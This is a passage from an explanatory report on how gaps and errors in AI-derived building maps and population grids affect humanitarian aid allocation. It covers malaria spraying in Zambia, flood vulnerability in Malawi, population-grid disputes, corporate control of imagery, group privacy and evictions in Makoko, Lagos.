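Even this contrast isn't clear evidence that poverty explains the difference. Maputo is a dense city, while Cabo Delgado is largely rural and has had an armed conflict. Google's map also had coverage gaps in Cabo Delgado. Poverty, settlement form and missing images could each lower agreement there.

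### How a study could separate the causes

Researchers could choose places where wealth and settlement form don't go together. They would need both wealthy and poor villages with scattered houses, and both wealthy districts and informal settlements with small, tightly packed roofs. Household surveys could measure wealth without relying on satellite images.

Independent teams would then outline every building from recent images and check a sample on the ground. They would have to include places that every existing map shows as empty, because a test limited to known settlements would leave out any village that all the maps missed. If recall were still lower in poorer places than in richer ones with similar roofs, density, image dates and cloud cover, poverty itself would be a more convincing explanation, though some unmeasured difference could still be responsible.

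An experiment would give stronger evidence about whether a lack of training labels causes the gap. Researchers could add extra local labels in randomly chosen rich and poor areas, retrain the model, and test it on buildings left out of the training data. Suppose recall starts at 0.85 in the rich areas and 0.60 in the poor ones. If the added labels raise recall to 0.87 and 0.82, a lack of labels was causing most of the gap. If recall in the poor areas rises only to 0.65, low-quality images or hard-to-detect houses are more likely causes.

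The University of Twente's *Gaming the Grid* outlines a similar student project, which would train models on samples with different mixes of wealth and visual features, then compare their accuracy in urban and rural areas and at different population densities. It has no results yet, but the project could show whether more varied training data helps the groups for which models now perform worst.

Researchers could test the effect of images separately by running one model on old and new images of the same village, allowing for houses built in between. An organisation that can't map every district at once could test the effect of attention by mapping districts in random order and comparing those mapped early with those not yet mapped. Researchers can't assign mapping laws at random, but they could compare cities on both sides of a border before and after one country changes its rules.

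## How do gaps in a map change who receives help?

The effect of leaving homes off a map depends on the rule an agency uses to allocate aid. A village with unmapped homes gets too little if planners send supplies in proportion to mapped homes, and it may get nothing if they choose only villages above a certain size. The clearest evidence comes from malaria spraying in Zambia, where researchers applied one planning rule to four building datasets.

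### One rule, four maps

Spraying teams lose time travelling between small hamlets, so recent campaigns in Zambia have prioritised settlements with at least 25 probable homes. In a 2025 study of Zambia, Chamberlain and colleagues applied this rule to the latest Microsoft, OSM, Google and Ecopia data available in October 2023. The datasets don't reliably show which buildings are homes, so they followed earlier campaigns and counted every building between 9 and 330 square metres as a probable home. They then added up the probable homes in and around each GRID3 settlement outline.

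| Building data | Settlements that qualify | Of these, settlements that qualify with no other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 12,982 | 89 |
| OSM | 20,330 | 1,957 |
| Google | 24,977 | 2,506 |
| Ecopia | 30,749 | 5,571 |

Ecopia's count, the largest, is 2.37 times Microsoft's, the smallest. This makes it 137% larger, but the study's abstract describes the variation as "over 230%", which is easy to misread.

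Of the 35,861 settlements that qualified with at least one dataset, only 9,738 qualified with all four, and 10,123 qualified with just one. Microsoft's list was shorter than Ecopia's, and 98% of the settlements on it also qualified with Ecopia's data.

GRID3 drew its settlement outlines from Ecopia's footprints, which could have biased the count in Ecopia's favour, so the researchers repeated it without the outlines, treating buildings within 100 metres of each other as one settlement. The totals fell slightly, but the datasets ranked in the same order, from 12,043 settlements with Microsoft's data to 29,032 with Ecopia's.

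The lists differed most in rural areas. In every province, the number of rural settlements that qualified with Microsoft's data was less than 65% of the number with Ecopia's, and in Western Province it was 21%. Large towns passed the cut-off far more consistently, but the amount of work they seemed to need varied greatly between datasets. In North-Western Province's one urban centre, Google's data showed 106,216 probable homes and OSM's showed 6,123.

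A new edition of the same dataset can also change the list, so a village could qualify one year and not the next even if it lost no houses. Between January and October 2023, the number of buildings in OSM for Northern Province rose from 243,627 to 350,379. Google's third edition had fewer buildings than its second in eight of Zambia's ten provinces.

The choice of map can determine whether a campaign appears to have succeeded. Chamberlain and colleagues took the 532 settlements in Western Province that qualified with all four datasets and supposed that teams had sprayed 50,000 homes there. Coverage would be about 60% with Ecopia's data, 74% with Google's, 83% with OSM's and 130% with Microsoft's. The usual target is 80%, so the same campaign would meet it with only two of the four maps.

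The study compares lists of settlements and has no data on who went unsprayed. Zambia has no official building map to check the lists against, and the longest list isn't necessarily the best, because it may count more shops and grain stores as homes. District teams also use local knowledge to make the final choice. A village that isn't on the spraying list may still get some protection, because Zambia's malaria plan includes such areas in its distributions of insecticide-treated bed nets, according to Martin and colleagues.

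### What a cut-off does to a small village

Suppose planners send insecticide only to villages with at least 25 homes. A village with 40 homes should qualify, but if the map shows only 60% of them, planners would count 24 and send none. If they instead sent insecticide in proportion to mapped homes, the village would get enough for 24 homes, which is 40% less than it needs.

Low recall in effect raises the cut-off:

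real homes needed to qualify = 25 ÷ recall

| Recall | Smallest village that qualifies |
|---|---|
| 100% | 25 homes |
| 90% | 28 homes |
| 80% | 32 homes |
| 60% | 42 homes |
| 40% | 63 homes |

A program might serve only villages with at least 25 mapped homes. If the map includes 90% of homes in one district and 60% in another, villages with 28 to 41 homes would qualify in the first district but not in the second, although planners apply the same rule to both.

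Chance also affects which villages near the cut-off qualify. If each home has a 60% chance of appearing on the map, independently of the others, about 44% of villages with 40 homes will have at least 25 mapped and qualify. False buildings can make a place qualify when it is too small. A hamlet of 20 homes would qualify if all of them were mapped and five rocks were marked as houses, and it could take the place of a larger village when money is short.

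Homes missing from a map can also make one village look like two. Suppose 40 homes stand along a road and the map misses the ten in the middle. If this leaves a gap of more than 100 metres, software that groups buildings by distance will treat the two ends as separate settlements of 15 homes each. Neither settlement qualifies, even though the map shows 30 of the village's homes.

Undercounts can do as much harm in places that qualify for a campaign as in places that fall below the cut-off. At 60% recall, a map would show 3,000 homes in a town of 5,000. The town would easily qualify, but the campaign would bring no insecticide for the other 2,000 homes, the same number it would miss by leaving out 50 villages of 40 homes. However, a team that runs out of insecticide in a town learns that the estimate was too low, while no team visits an excluded village to discover the mistake.

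### Mapped houses in the wrong category

Some agencies also want to know how well each house would withstand a flood. If that estimate is wrong, a house can be on the map and still get the wrong priority. *Auditing Flood Vulnerability Geo-Intelligence Workflow for Biases* (Masinde, Gevaert and colleagues, 2024) examined an experimental system for Karonga, a flood-prone district in northern Malawi. The system used images collected by the Malawi Red Cross and 510, a data initiative of the Netherlands Red Cross.

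One model classified roofs in drone images as thatch or iron sheet. Another classified walls in street-level photographs, some of which a volunteer had taken from a motorbike with a helmet camera. The system linked the results to OSM building outlines and put each house in one of three classes:

- **Permanent:** an iron roof and brick or concrete walls.
- **Semi-permanent:** a mixture of permanent and traditional materials.
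- **Traditional:** a thatched roof and walls of a weaker material, such as mud.

It then combined the class with household information, such as age, health and education, so that planners could prioritize the most vulnerable people.

The roof model had an overall accuracy of 81% but found only 49% of thatched roofs, which looked much like the bare ground around them. The 49% is a rough figure because only about 40 of the 1,451 buildings had thatched roofs.

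The wall model's developers trained it to recognise only brick and concrete because they had few photographs of other materials. In a survey of 955 households in one part of Karonga, about 26% had walls of other or mixed materials.

Together, these faults could move a family from the highest priority to the lowest. Suppose the family's house has mud walls and a thatched roof. The wall model has to classify the mud as brick or concrete, so the house counts as semi-permanent even if the roof model correctly identifies the thatch. If the roof model misclassifies the thatch as iron, the house counts as permanent. As described, the system cannot put any house in the traditional class from its images, because the wall model has no category for weaker walls.

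The classes are so broad that a brick house with a thatched roof and a mud house with an iron roof both count as semi-permanent, though their walls may hold up very differently in a flood.

Masinde and colleagues advise against using the system until its developers fix these problems. Because the system was experimental, the audit identifies people who could lose help rather than people who did. It also shows that adding every missing building to a map would not be enough if planners relied on faulty descriptions of those buildings.

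### Are rural people missing from population grids?

Many agencies plan with population grids rather than their own building counts. These grids spread census totals over small cells. A 2025 test of five widely used grids suggested that they leave out more than half of rural people, but the makers of several grids strongly dispute this.

Before a new reservoir floods a valley, the authorities usually count the people who will have to move. In *Global gridded population datasets systematically underrepresent rural population*, Láng-Ritter, Keskinen and Tenkanen (2025) compared these counts from 307 dam projects in 35 countries with the number of people that global population grids placed inside each future reservoir five to nine years before the dam was finished.

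All five population grids showed too few people. The bias ranged from −53% for WorldPop's grid to −84% for GHS-POP, the JRC's grid. At Na Hang in Vietnam, where a reservoir displaced 4,000 people, a grid with a bias of −53% would show only about 1,900 of them. Láng-Ritter and colleagues found no clear link between a country's income and the size of the error. They suspect that censuses miss many rural people.

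In *Reply to: Global gridded population datasets systematically underrepresent rural population*, Uhl, Thomson and colleagues argue that the test counts people as missing when the grids have only put them in the wrong place. The models behind the grids treat lakes and reservoirs as unchanging and leave out buildings that no longer exist. If a model's water map already shows a reservoir, the model puts nobody there and assigns the valley's residents to nearby cells, even for a year before the valley flooded. Uhl and colleagues estimate that reservoirs cause such errors for less than 2% of the world's rural population.

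WorldPop's *Global population data experts refute claims of systematic rural underrepresentation* adds that differences between the grids largely disappear when the comparison includes land up to five kilometres from the reservoirs. This fits the explanation that the grids put people in the wrong places. But all the grids depend on censuses, so they could agree even if the censuses had missed people.

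In *Billions uncounted?*, Koebe, Letouzé and colleagues (2026) raise further objections. The project at Brombachsee in Germany took almost 30 years, and the settlements changed hands early on. Residents had probably left by the date of the grid, but still counted as resettled. Also, 203 of the 307 sites are in China. Without them, the bias of GRUMP, another of the grids, shrinks from −67% to −12%, while WorldPop's grows from −53% to −71%. The test is therefore a poor guide to which grid is best.

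Their objection about Rothsee, a second German site, is weaker. They point out that about 13 people lived there, so an error of a few people looks large as a percentage. The small population makes the results for Germany unreliable, but it hardly affects the main figures, because Láng-Ritter and colleagues added up the people at all the sites before calculating the bias.

The evidence doesn't support the claim that population grids miss half of all rural people. Koebe and colleagues calculate that the claim would mean 1 billion to 2.6 billion people were uncounted. WorldPop's bias shrank from about −80% in 2000 to −32% in 2010, and the test includes no later years. The test used a version of WorldPop's grid that could place people outside mapped settlements, so its results may not apply to newer grids that can't.

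Koebe and colleagues acknowledge that population grids typically assign people from small rural settlements to the nearest larger one. If a grid counts 300 villagers as residents of a nearby town of 5,000, the district will order the right number of vaccine doses for all 5,300 people, but its planners will see no reason to send a team to the village.

### Has a gap ever changed who got help?

Documented cases are rare, and the clearest ones involve older records rather than AI-derived maps. In Zambia's Sinda District, the 2018 spraying campaign fell well short of its goal of covering the whole district because headcounts were too low. In the DRC, health workers didn't know about the villages along the Lokoro River until GRID3's data showed settlements there.

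There seems to be no published case of a village being missed because of a gap in an AI-derived map. This is only weak evidence that such cases don't happen, because they are hard to observe. For example, Zambian teams using the Reveal tool could correct its maps only in places they visited, so they had no way to discover a village that planners had left out.

Evidence from polio campaigns in northern Nigeria is less direct. *Geospatial Settlement Data and Immunization Reach in Polio SIAs* (Shehu, Metiboba and colleagues, 2026) compares four states where vaccination teams carried trackers. In Kebbi, almost every settlement on the official list had map coordinates, and tracking showed that teams reached an average of 93% of mapped settlements. In Zamfara, 92% of settlements had coordinates and teams reached about 85%. Four states are too few to separate the effect of the coordinates from that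 of insecurity or terrain. The researchers work for eHealth Africa, which manages the settlement list.

In Zamfara, campaigns that reached more settlements tended to vaccinate fewer children. Three of the four states recorded vaccinating 159% to 178% of the children they targeted. The targets may have been too low, or some children may have been recorded more than once. In either case, these totals can't show which children the teams missed.

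People can also be on the map and still go without help. The International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC, 2018) lists unmapped places as one reason that aid misses people, but it also describes people who can't get aid because they lack documents. In the vaccination project in Maniema, Alleman and colleagues found that children who had never been vaccinated had mostly missed out because of what their carers knew or believed about vaccination. Access problems such as distance mattered more for children who had started their vaccinations but not finished them. A better map can help a vaccination team find a village, but parents there may still refuse because they fear side effects.

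Funding also affects who receives help. In Zambia, the odds that a team sprayed a home were 1.83 times as high where outside partners funded and supervised the campaign as where they gave only technical help.

### Compared with an old census or no map

A map with gaps may still be better than the records it replaces. *Accuracy and impact of spatial aids based upon satellite enumeration* (Bridges, Pollard and colleagues, 2018), which Martin and colleagues later cited, compared spraying coverage in three Zambian districts. Based on interviews with residents, coverage was higher in the two districts with satellite-based maps than in the district without such maps. The difference was wider when surveyors counted only homes with a card to prove that a team had sprayed them, at 65% and 66% compared with 36%.

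The programme's partners chose which districts got the maps, so the districts may have differed in other ways. After the researchers adjusted for house size and materials, only the district that also had maps on tablets did clearly better than the district without maps. The result still suggests that teams with detailed maps tend to miss fewer homes.

These maps were made by hand, but they had gaps too. Overall, the mappers counted 94% as many homes as surveyors later found on the ground, but only 55% as many in the worst-mapped spraying area. At that rate, a village of 40 homes would appear to have 22 and miss the cut-off of 25, so the problem isn't unique to AI-derived maps.

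An old census tends to miss different people from those a map misses. Suppose two villages each have 40 homes today. One has grown by 3% a year since a census ten years ago, so the census would have recorded about 30 homes there. The other didn't exist then, so the census would have recorded none of its homes.

| | Established village | New village |
|---|---|---|
| Homes today | 40 | 40 |
| Homes in the ten-year-old census | 30 | 0 |
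| Homes on a map with 60% recall | 24 | 24 |

With a cut-off of 25 homes, planners who use the census include the established village and leave out the new one, while planners who use the map leave out both. If they instead distribute supplies in proportion to the number of homes recorded, planners who use the map send each village 60% of what it needs. Those who use the census send the established village 75% and the new one nothing. If the map's recall were 65%, it would show 26 homes in each village, and both would pass the cut-off.

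In the Zambia comparison, the four datasets agreed most in Sinda district, where 82% of the settlements that qualified with any dataset qualified with all four. Switching from the old headcounts to any of these maps would probably have mattered more there than choosing between the maps, though planners in 2018 had earlier data. In seven other districts, more than 45% of qualifying settlements did so with only one dataset, so planners there would have less reason to trust any single map over a local list of villages.

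## Who decides what is mapped, and can being mapped do harm?

Google, Microsoft and a few satellite companies decide much of what AI-derived maps show. They choose which areas to cover, when to update the data and who may see the images behind it. The people who live in the mapped houses rarely have a say. Being mapped can bring a village vaccines or a clinic, but it could also help an armed group or a developer find it. So far, there is more argument than evidence about that danger. Lagos authorities demolished thousands of homes in a settlement that residents had mapped, but there seems to be no published evidence that the authorities used the map.

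### What the companies decide

Companies have paid for maps that governments had not. Anyone can download Google's building footprints for free, while no African government offers a national equivalent. Google argues that in poorer countries such data may not exist otherwise, because money is scarce or conflict stops people from recording it. Google also benefits, because it uses the data to add buildings to Google Maps.

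The free licences limit Google's power over its users. Anyone may copy and republish the footprints, and Google plans to keep old editions online. The Centre for Humanitarian Data, part of the UN coordination office OCHA, has republished them as *Google Open Buildings* in a format that suits cloud computing. If Google ended the project, agencies could keep using the files they already have.

Updating those files would be harder, because agencies would need a model and recent satellite images, which the dataset doesn't include. Google last ran its model for the footprints in May 2023 and hopes to refresh them, but gives no date. A neighbourhood built in 2024 will stay off this map until Google decides to run the model again.

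Users also depend on which countries Google chooses to cover. The World Bank's *Open Buildings from Google*, a worked example in code, uses buildings in Patagonia, Argentina, because Google had no data for Türkiye.

Maria Haas, a data protection researcher at Maastricht University, argues on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) that relief agencies lose independence when they rely on data from organisations with other agendas. The ICRC also publishes *Professional Standards for Protection Work* (2024), a set of rules for organisations that protect people in armed conflict and other violence. It tells them to identify and manage their dependence on technology suppliers, and to make sure they can keep a digital tool running for as long as a programme needs it.

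Free maps may also weaken local mapping. A finance ministry that can download building maps for free has less reason to pay surveyors, and a country without surveyors can't easily check the downloaded maps. The Data Responsibility Working Group's *Data Responsibility in Humanitarian Action* (2023), guidance that UN agencies and aid organisations wrote together, asks humanitarians to strengthen local and national capacity and not undermine it. However, nobody seems to have measured whether free corporate maps have led mapping agencies to lose staff or funding.

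The same guidance lists the weak representation of local organisations, and of the people the data describe, as a common problem in humanitarian data work. A resident who objects to a map has few ways to challenge it. Google gives an e-mail address for feedback but doesn't explain how it would handle a request to remove a village, and its terms disclaim liability as far as the law allows. Even if the next edition left the village out, old editions and other people's copies would still show it. OpenStreetMap lets residents edit the map themselves, but other users can add the village back.

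Governments can keep more control if they own the images. PLACE's *AI Has a Geography Problem* describes an arrangement in which PLACE collects aerial and street-level images with national mapping agencies, and the governments own the data. This makes ministries less dependent on foreign companies. But some residents have more to fear from their own government than from Google, and government ownership doesn't necessarily give residents any control.

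### When a supplier withholds images

Map makers depend on the companies that supply their satellite images. In 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, the Californian satellite company Planet Labs restricted its images of the region. The American Bazaar's *Key Iran war photos withheld by satellite company Planet Labs* (2026) reports that the company first delayed new images by 96 hours and then, in March, by 14 days. On 4 April it told customers that it would indefinitely withhold images taken from 9 March onward. Planet expected the restriction to last until the war ended.

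Planet was complying with a US government request, according to Shakil (2026) in *Satellite firm Planet Labs indefinitely withhold Iran war images*. In an e-mail quoted in The Free Press Journal's *Eyes in the sky go dark*, the company described the request as voluntary and said it went to all satellite image providers. Vantor, another provider, also limited access to images of parts of the Middle East, but told Gohd, in *'It probably will start a precedent'*, that it was not responding to a specific government request.

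There is a case for withholding satellite images of Iran, because armies use such images to choose targets. But the request came from the U.S. government, which was fighting in the war, so one side influenced what outsiders could see. The GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) describes the effect on reporters, who use satellite images to check what an attack hit. The Business and Human Rights Centre asked Planet in May to respond for *Planet Labs suspends access to Iran satellite imagery indefinitely at U.S. request*, but the company did not reply.

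TEMPO and the Munich atlas both used Planet's images, so a lasting restriction on those images could leave a region out of future editions. A restriction could do more harm after a disaster. If every supplier had delayed its images by 14 days, the early damage maps in Venezuela could not have been made. Planet described its new policy as "managed access", so some approved users may still have received images that the public could not see.

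### Three ideas of a fair map

Companies and donors also have to decide which places' maps to improve first. They could aim for equal accuracy everywhere, give priority to the places in greatest need, or guarantee every place a minimum standard. These aims can lead to different choices even when everyone agrees on the facts.

Suppose an agency has $30,000 to improve the map of three districts, one on the coast, one in a town and one in a forest, with 10,000 homes each. Every $1,000 raises recall, the share of homes that appear on the map, by one percentage point in one district. The coast is exposed to cyclones, and 10% of its homes are likely to need emergency aid in the coming year, compared with 1% in the town and the forest.

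| | Now | Equal accuracy | Priority to need | Minimum of 50%, then need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall in the town | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Recall on the coast | 60% | 65% | 90% | 80% |
| Recall in the forest | 40% | 65% | 40% | 50% |
| Homes in need but not on the map | 470 | 395 | 170 | 260 |
| The same, if the forest is the district at risk | 650 | 395 | 620 | 530 |

Each of the three plans adds 3,000 homes to the map, and they differ only in whose homes they add. The equal accuracy plan spends most of the money on the forest, which has the worst map. The priority to need plan spends all of it on the coast and leaves the fewest homes that need help off the map. The third plan first brings the forest up to 50%, then spends the remaining $20,000 on the coast.

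If the agency has misjudged the risk (last row), giving priority to need does little better than spending nothing, while aiming for equal accuracy misses the same number of homes as before. The right choice therefore depends on how well the agency knows where the need is.

Haas describes the humanitarian principle of impartiality as a commitment to serve people on the basis of need alone. But she warns that data from conflicts and disasters may cluster where donors have funded projects or where the media have reported, and that the output of a model trained on such data can reflect past attention rather than urgency. The forest in the example might seem safe only because nobody has counted its people or recorded its floods.

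A guaranteed minimum helps protect against this mistake. It also fits the working group's guidance, which calls for special efforts to include people who are marginalised or otherwise "invisible". The level is hard to choose. Under Zambia's 25-home rule for spraying, a recall of 50% would still exclude villages with fewer than 50 homes. Raising recall in the forest to 80% would let smaller villages qualify, but would cost $40,000, more than the whole budget.

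Equal accuracy has a different weakness, because an agency could achieve it by making the best maps worse. Deleting half of the town's mapped homes would make the districts more equal but help nobody. Equality of opportunity, the measure that researchers used to audit maps of Tanzania and the Philippines, can reveal unequal treatment but not which district to improve first.

For most agencies, mapping every place to a modest minimum standard first, and then prioritizing the places with the greatest need, seems the most defensible order. An agency can't rank places by need if some of them are barely mapped.

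### What a map without names can reveal

The position and pattern of buildings can reveal a good deal about the people inside, even though a building footprint doesn't include a name, a religion or an ethnic group. Shelters in regular rows may be a refugee camp. A cluster that appears soon after fighting may house people who fled it. Someone who already knows that a minority lives in a certain valley could use a map to find every hamlet there.

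Satellite images can reveal the same things, so the map mainly makes searching faster. Searching a large forest by eye takes thousands of hours, as the tracing of "ghost roads" showed. With a footprint file, one person could list every cluster of 10 to 50 buildings in the same forest without looking at any images. An attacker who already knows where a village is would gain little from the file.

The working group's guidance calls this kind of information *demographically identifiable information*, meaning that it allows someone to identify a group by factors such as ethnicity, religion, occupation or location, even if nobody in the group is named. The guidance classes it as non-personal data but warns that such data can still be sensitive. Data count as sensitive if disclosing them without authorisation is likely to harm a person or group, or to damage an organisation's work or reputation.

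By this definition, the same map can be harmless in one place and dangerous in another. The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Introducing the Working Draft of the OCHA Data Responsibility Guidelines* gives the example of a list of clinics, which could expose patients and staff to attack in a war but would probably not be sensitive after a natural disaster. A map of a peaceful district may also become dangerous when fighting starts, and by then anyone could have a copy.

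A group can be harmed even if none of its members is identified. The IASC's *Operational Guidance on Data Responsibility in Humanitarian Action* (first edition, 2021) lists targeted attacks, exclusion and stigma among the possible results of revealing a community's location. The IASC is the committee through which UN agencies and other aid organisations coordinate. Its warning doesn't describe an actual case in which a building map led to an attack.

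### Why individual consent fits badly

Privacy rules usually protect individuals. A hospital, for example, asks a patient before it shares her records and can leave her out if she refuses. But people can also be harmed as members of a group. Someone can set fire to a minority village without knowing who lives in each house. Group privacy is the idea that, because of such harms, a group can also have an interest in controlling information about itself.

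In a village of 40 homes, if one family refuses to appear on the map and the map maker deletes its house, the other 39 still show where the family lives. If only one family agrees, publishing its house alone reveals where the village is. The map maker could instead require everyone to agree, but if each household had a 95% chance of saying yes, independently of the others, all 40 would agree only about 13% of the time (0.95⁴⁰).

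Consent is even harder to get for satellite images, because nobody meets the people being photographed. *Drones/UAVs and remote sensing* (Marelli, 2024), a chapter of the ICRC's data protection handbook, describes individual consent as generally unrealistic for humanitarian drone work and adds that many of the same considerations could apply to satellites. An organisation would find it almost impossible to ask everyone in an area. People in distress may not feel free to refuse, and consent isn't free if they can't leave the area the drone is filming.

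A community leader's approval doesn't solve the legal problem, since data protection law requires consent from the individual concerned. Giving approval can also put the leader in danger. Marelli describes a hypothetical case in which local leaders approve a drone flight and the drone accidentally photographs an illegal activity. The group behind the activity might then punish the leaders for allowing the flight. Meeting with leaders is still useful for telling people about a project and hearing objections.

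An organisation that can't get consent needs another legal basis for handling personal data, such as protecting someone's life. Marelli thinks a search for missing people would probably qualify, but mapping outside a specific emergency probably would not. Organisations such as the ICRC, whose mandates come from national or international law, may be able to rely on the public interest instead.

Data protection law may not apply to most building footprints, because an outline in a town doesn't identify anyone. A lone farmhouse is a less clear case, since its location may identify one family. The *Syria Information Sharing Protocol* (2025), which sets out how aid organisations in Syria should share data, includes location among the details that can identify a person. A law that protects only identifiable individuals could therefore cover the farmhouse but leave a minority village unprotected.

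### What humanitarian rules require

Aid organisations have written rules that cover groups as well as individuals. The working group's 2023 guidance explicitly includes geospatial data. It recommends that organisations agree early in an emergency on which types of data are sensitive and how to share them. It also recommends that affected people take part in these decisions where conditions allow. According to the guidance, humanitarians used its first edition in at least 20 emergencies. It isn't a compliance standard, and an organisation's own policies and legal duties take precedence over it.

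OCHA has stricter rules for itself. The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Revised OCHA Data Responsibility Guidelines*, dated January 2025, sets a minimum standard for all operational data that OCHA manages and for data from activities it coordinates, such as needs assessments.

*Professional Standards for Protection Work* is firmer, and forbids an organisation from using a digital technology whose significant harms it can't prevent or reduce. The organisation must also show that a tool is safe and effective and consult affected people before using it at scale. If local people object, it must respect their concerns and consider not using the tool.

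Marelli suggests that organisations using aerial images share their findings instead of the images, fly higher so that people are harder to recognise, and delete the data when an emergency is over. He also strongly encourages them to set up complaint procedures so that people can have data corrected or erased. If volunteers help read the images, the organisation should vet and train them, record what they do and keep the material within the group.

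That last piece of advice is hard to follow in open humanitarian mapping, which relies on many volunteers and publishes its results. It makes more sense for drone images of a conflict than for satellite images of an earthquake, where secrecy would cause delays and probably protect few people.

None of these rules binds a company that publishes a world map independently. The working group addresses its guidance to private companies involved in humanitarian action, but cannot enforce it. If an aid agency decides not to publish its own map of a camp, the camp may still appear in a company's dataset.

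### Areas that Google leaves blank

Google leaves conflict zones and other sensitive areas out of its building footprints to protect people at risk, so some of the gaps that researchers found in Cabo Delgado and North Kivu may be deliberate.

Users can't tell which places are protected, because a protected place looks like any other blank area on the map. Google's list of covered countries leaves out South Sudan, Mali, Chad, Myanmar and Pakistan, but the company doesn't explain any of these omissions and says that the list may change. The list includes Sudan, Somalia and the DRC, although all three have had recent armed conflicts.

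Leaving a place off a map also gives it only limited protection. Google Earth Pro shows the satellite images that Google used for its footprints, and other companies decide for themselves what to map. Chad isn't on Google's list, but Microsoft's TEMPO shows the refugee camp at Métché. Omitting the camp works only if every map maker does it, and even then an army with its own satellites could find it.

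These gaps hinder relief agencies, because people in a conflict zone are among those most likely to need food, vaccines and shelter, and a blank map makes them harder to count. A company weighing this harm against the risk of attack needs to know who is fighting, what the combatants can already see and what residents want. Google doesn't explain how it decides or whether it consults residents.

### Evictions in Makoko

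Makoko, a settlement of stilt houses in the Lagos lagoon, has had evictions both before and after it appeared on a public map. In 2019 it was not on any city plan or map, according to *Drone project aims to put floating Lagos slum on map* (Lebur, 2019), but the authorities knew where it was. Amnesty International's *Nigeria* (2006) reports that bulldozers and armed police arrived without notice in April 2005 and left about 3,000 people homeless in three days. *Destroying Africa’s oldest and best known slum Makoko* (Ojo and Meynen, 2012) describes another demolition in July 2012, which displaced more than 3,000. According to Urbanet's *Mapping Makoko*, a 2017 eviction forced out thousands more, and the Lagos High Court ruled it unconstitutional the same year.

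In September 2019, Code for Africa, a civic technology and data journalism organisation, began mapping Makoko with its residents and HOT. Young people from the settlement learned to fly drones and record locations with GPS, and the team published the map on OpenStreetMap.

The largest of these evictions with a published count began six years later, in late December 2025. Demolition crews destroyed more than 3,000 homes and displaced 10,000 people, according to local advocacy groups cited in AP's *Mass evictions in Lagos displace thousands* (2026). The Institute for Security Studies reports that security forces and armed militia carried out some of the demolitions.

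allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026) gives both sides of the dispute. The state government says that it served notices for more than two years. It also says that it was clearing land within 100 metres of a power line, which residents call an excuse. Slum Dwellers International's *Solidarity with Makoko* (2026), a statement from a network of residents' federations, cites reports that the demolitions went beyond the legal limit. In July 2026 an official defended a project to reclaim land from the lagoon at Makoko. As Agbo (2026), in *Makoko waterfront reclamation in Lagos approved by FG, state govt*, reports, the official said that it had passed environmental assessments and had all the necessary approvals.

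There is no documented link between the map and the evictions in Makoko. Officials hardly needed a map to find the settlement, since it lies beside the Third Mainland Bridge and crews had demolished parts of it before. The latest eviction displaced more people than those of 2005 and 2012, but the value of the land and the government's plans could explain that on their own. Residents had been evicted before Makoko was mapped, and the map did not protect them in 2025.

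Makoko is a poor guide to the risk for a remote minority village or a hidden camp. An attacker learns most from a map that shows places outsiders don't already know about, and harm in those places would also be the hardest to trace back to the map. The lack of documented cases of harm is therefore only weak evidence that building footprints are safe.

Another fear in Lagos concerns official records. In July 2026 the state began to document informal uses of public space and told occupants to present ownership papers (Agbo, 2026, *Lagos govt begins documentation of informal public spaces*). The government says it wants to protect land reserved for infrastructure and set clear rules for temporary use. People without papers could lose their place, and building footprints would make it easier to list every structure on reserved land. This remains a fear, as there is no report that Lagos has used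 an AI-derived map in this way. A city could also use footprints to find untaxed houses, though the tax might pay for drains and roads in the same neighbourhoods.

### Why residents put themselves on the map

Many of the people who mapped Makoko thought it more dangerous to be left off the map than to be on it. Devex's *Mapping Makoko* explains that planners and investors may take an unmapped settlement for empty land, and others may take it over. A settlement that isn't in the city's plans also has a weak claim to water, drains or a clinic. The overlooked villages on the Lokoro River in the DRC are a documented, small-scale case of such harm.

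Residents of Makoko had already received what one of them called subtle threats of eviction, and he told CNN that they still feared losing their homes and land. A Lagos commissioner denied that the state was behind evictions in waterfront communities. CNN reports that the mapping eased residents' fears somewhat, and Code for Africa hoped it might lead to new development plans.

The project also taught some residents new skills. Hannah Shemede, one of the young women on the mapping team, told the Pulitzer Center (2020), "Now I can fly a drone and map anywhere." The Pulitzer Center helped fund the project. These accounts come mostly from people who took part in it or supported it, so they can't show how many of Makoko's residents wanted the map.

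The map also didn't settle how many residents there are. In 2026, Slum Dwellers International put the figure at more than 80,000, while the Institute for Security Studies put it at nearly 300,000. A map can show that houses stood in a place before bulldozers came, which could support a claim for compensation, but it doesn't give residents a right to the land.

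## What narrows the gaps or limits their harm?

A few hours of labelling can adapt a building model to one city, and checking randomly chosen places can correct a district's building count without changing the map. Neither remedy shows a field team where to find every home missing from the map. Finding those homes takes sharper or newer images, a second map, or people who know the place. Researchers have measured how some of these remedies affect accuracy, but they have much less evidence that any of them brought help to more people.

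### Labels from the place itself

In *Fast building segmentation from satellite imagery and few local labels*, Robinson, Ortiz and colleagues (2022) trained a model for Amman, Jordan, using only local examples. In satellite images from 2010 they outlined 437 buildings and 90 patches of road or other ground, all within 4 of the 582 square kilometres they wanted to map. They did the same with an image from 2020, using 367 labels. They then compared the local models with the best of three ready-made models by counting buildings in 29 random squares, each 200 metres wide.

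| Model | Buildings found, 2010 | R² of counts, 2010 | Buildings found, 2020 | R² of counts, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made | 91% | 0.76 | 89% | 0.67 |
| Local | 87% | 0.93 | 84% | 0.84 |

The ready-made model found slightly more of the buildings but often merged neighbouring ones, which made its counts inaccurate. An experienced person can draw about six labels a minute, so drawing all the outlines for both years, including those for testing, would take about five hours. Counts stopped improving after 100 to 200 labels, but footprint shapes kept improving. The method deletes shapes under 30 square metres, so it would leave out many of the smallest homes.

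The Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team (HOT) told Omdena, a company that runs collaborative AI projects, that small local datasets produce better models than a global one. The results from Amman support this for counting buildings but not for finding them. The shadow experiments in American cities support it more strongly, because about 110 labelled images from the new city closed most of the gap.

Unlabelled images can replace some of the labels needed to train a mapping model. *SLUM-i* (2026) tests this in seven cities, on the task of marking informal settlements rather than outlining houses. In four of the cities, a model trained on 30% of the labels plus unlabelled images did at least as well as the same network trained on all the labels. Its overlap score was 0.896 against 0.881 in Medellín, and 0.747 against 0.726 in El Daein, Sudan. In the other three cities, training on all the labels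 still worked better.

### Ramp and fAIr

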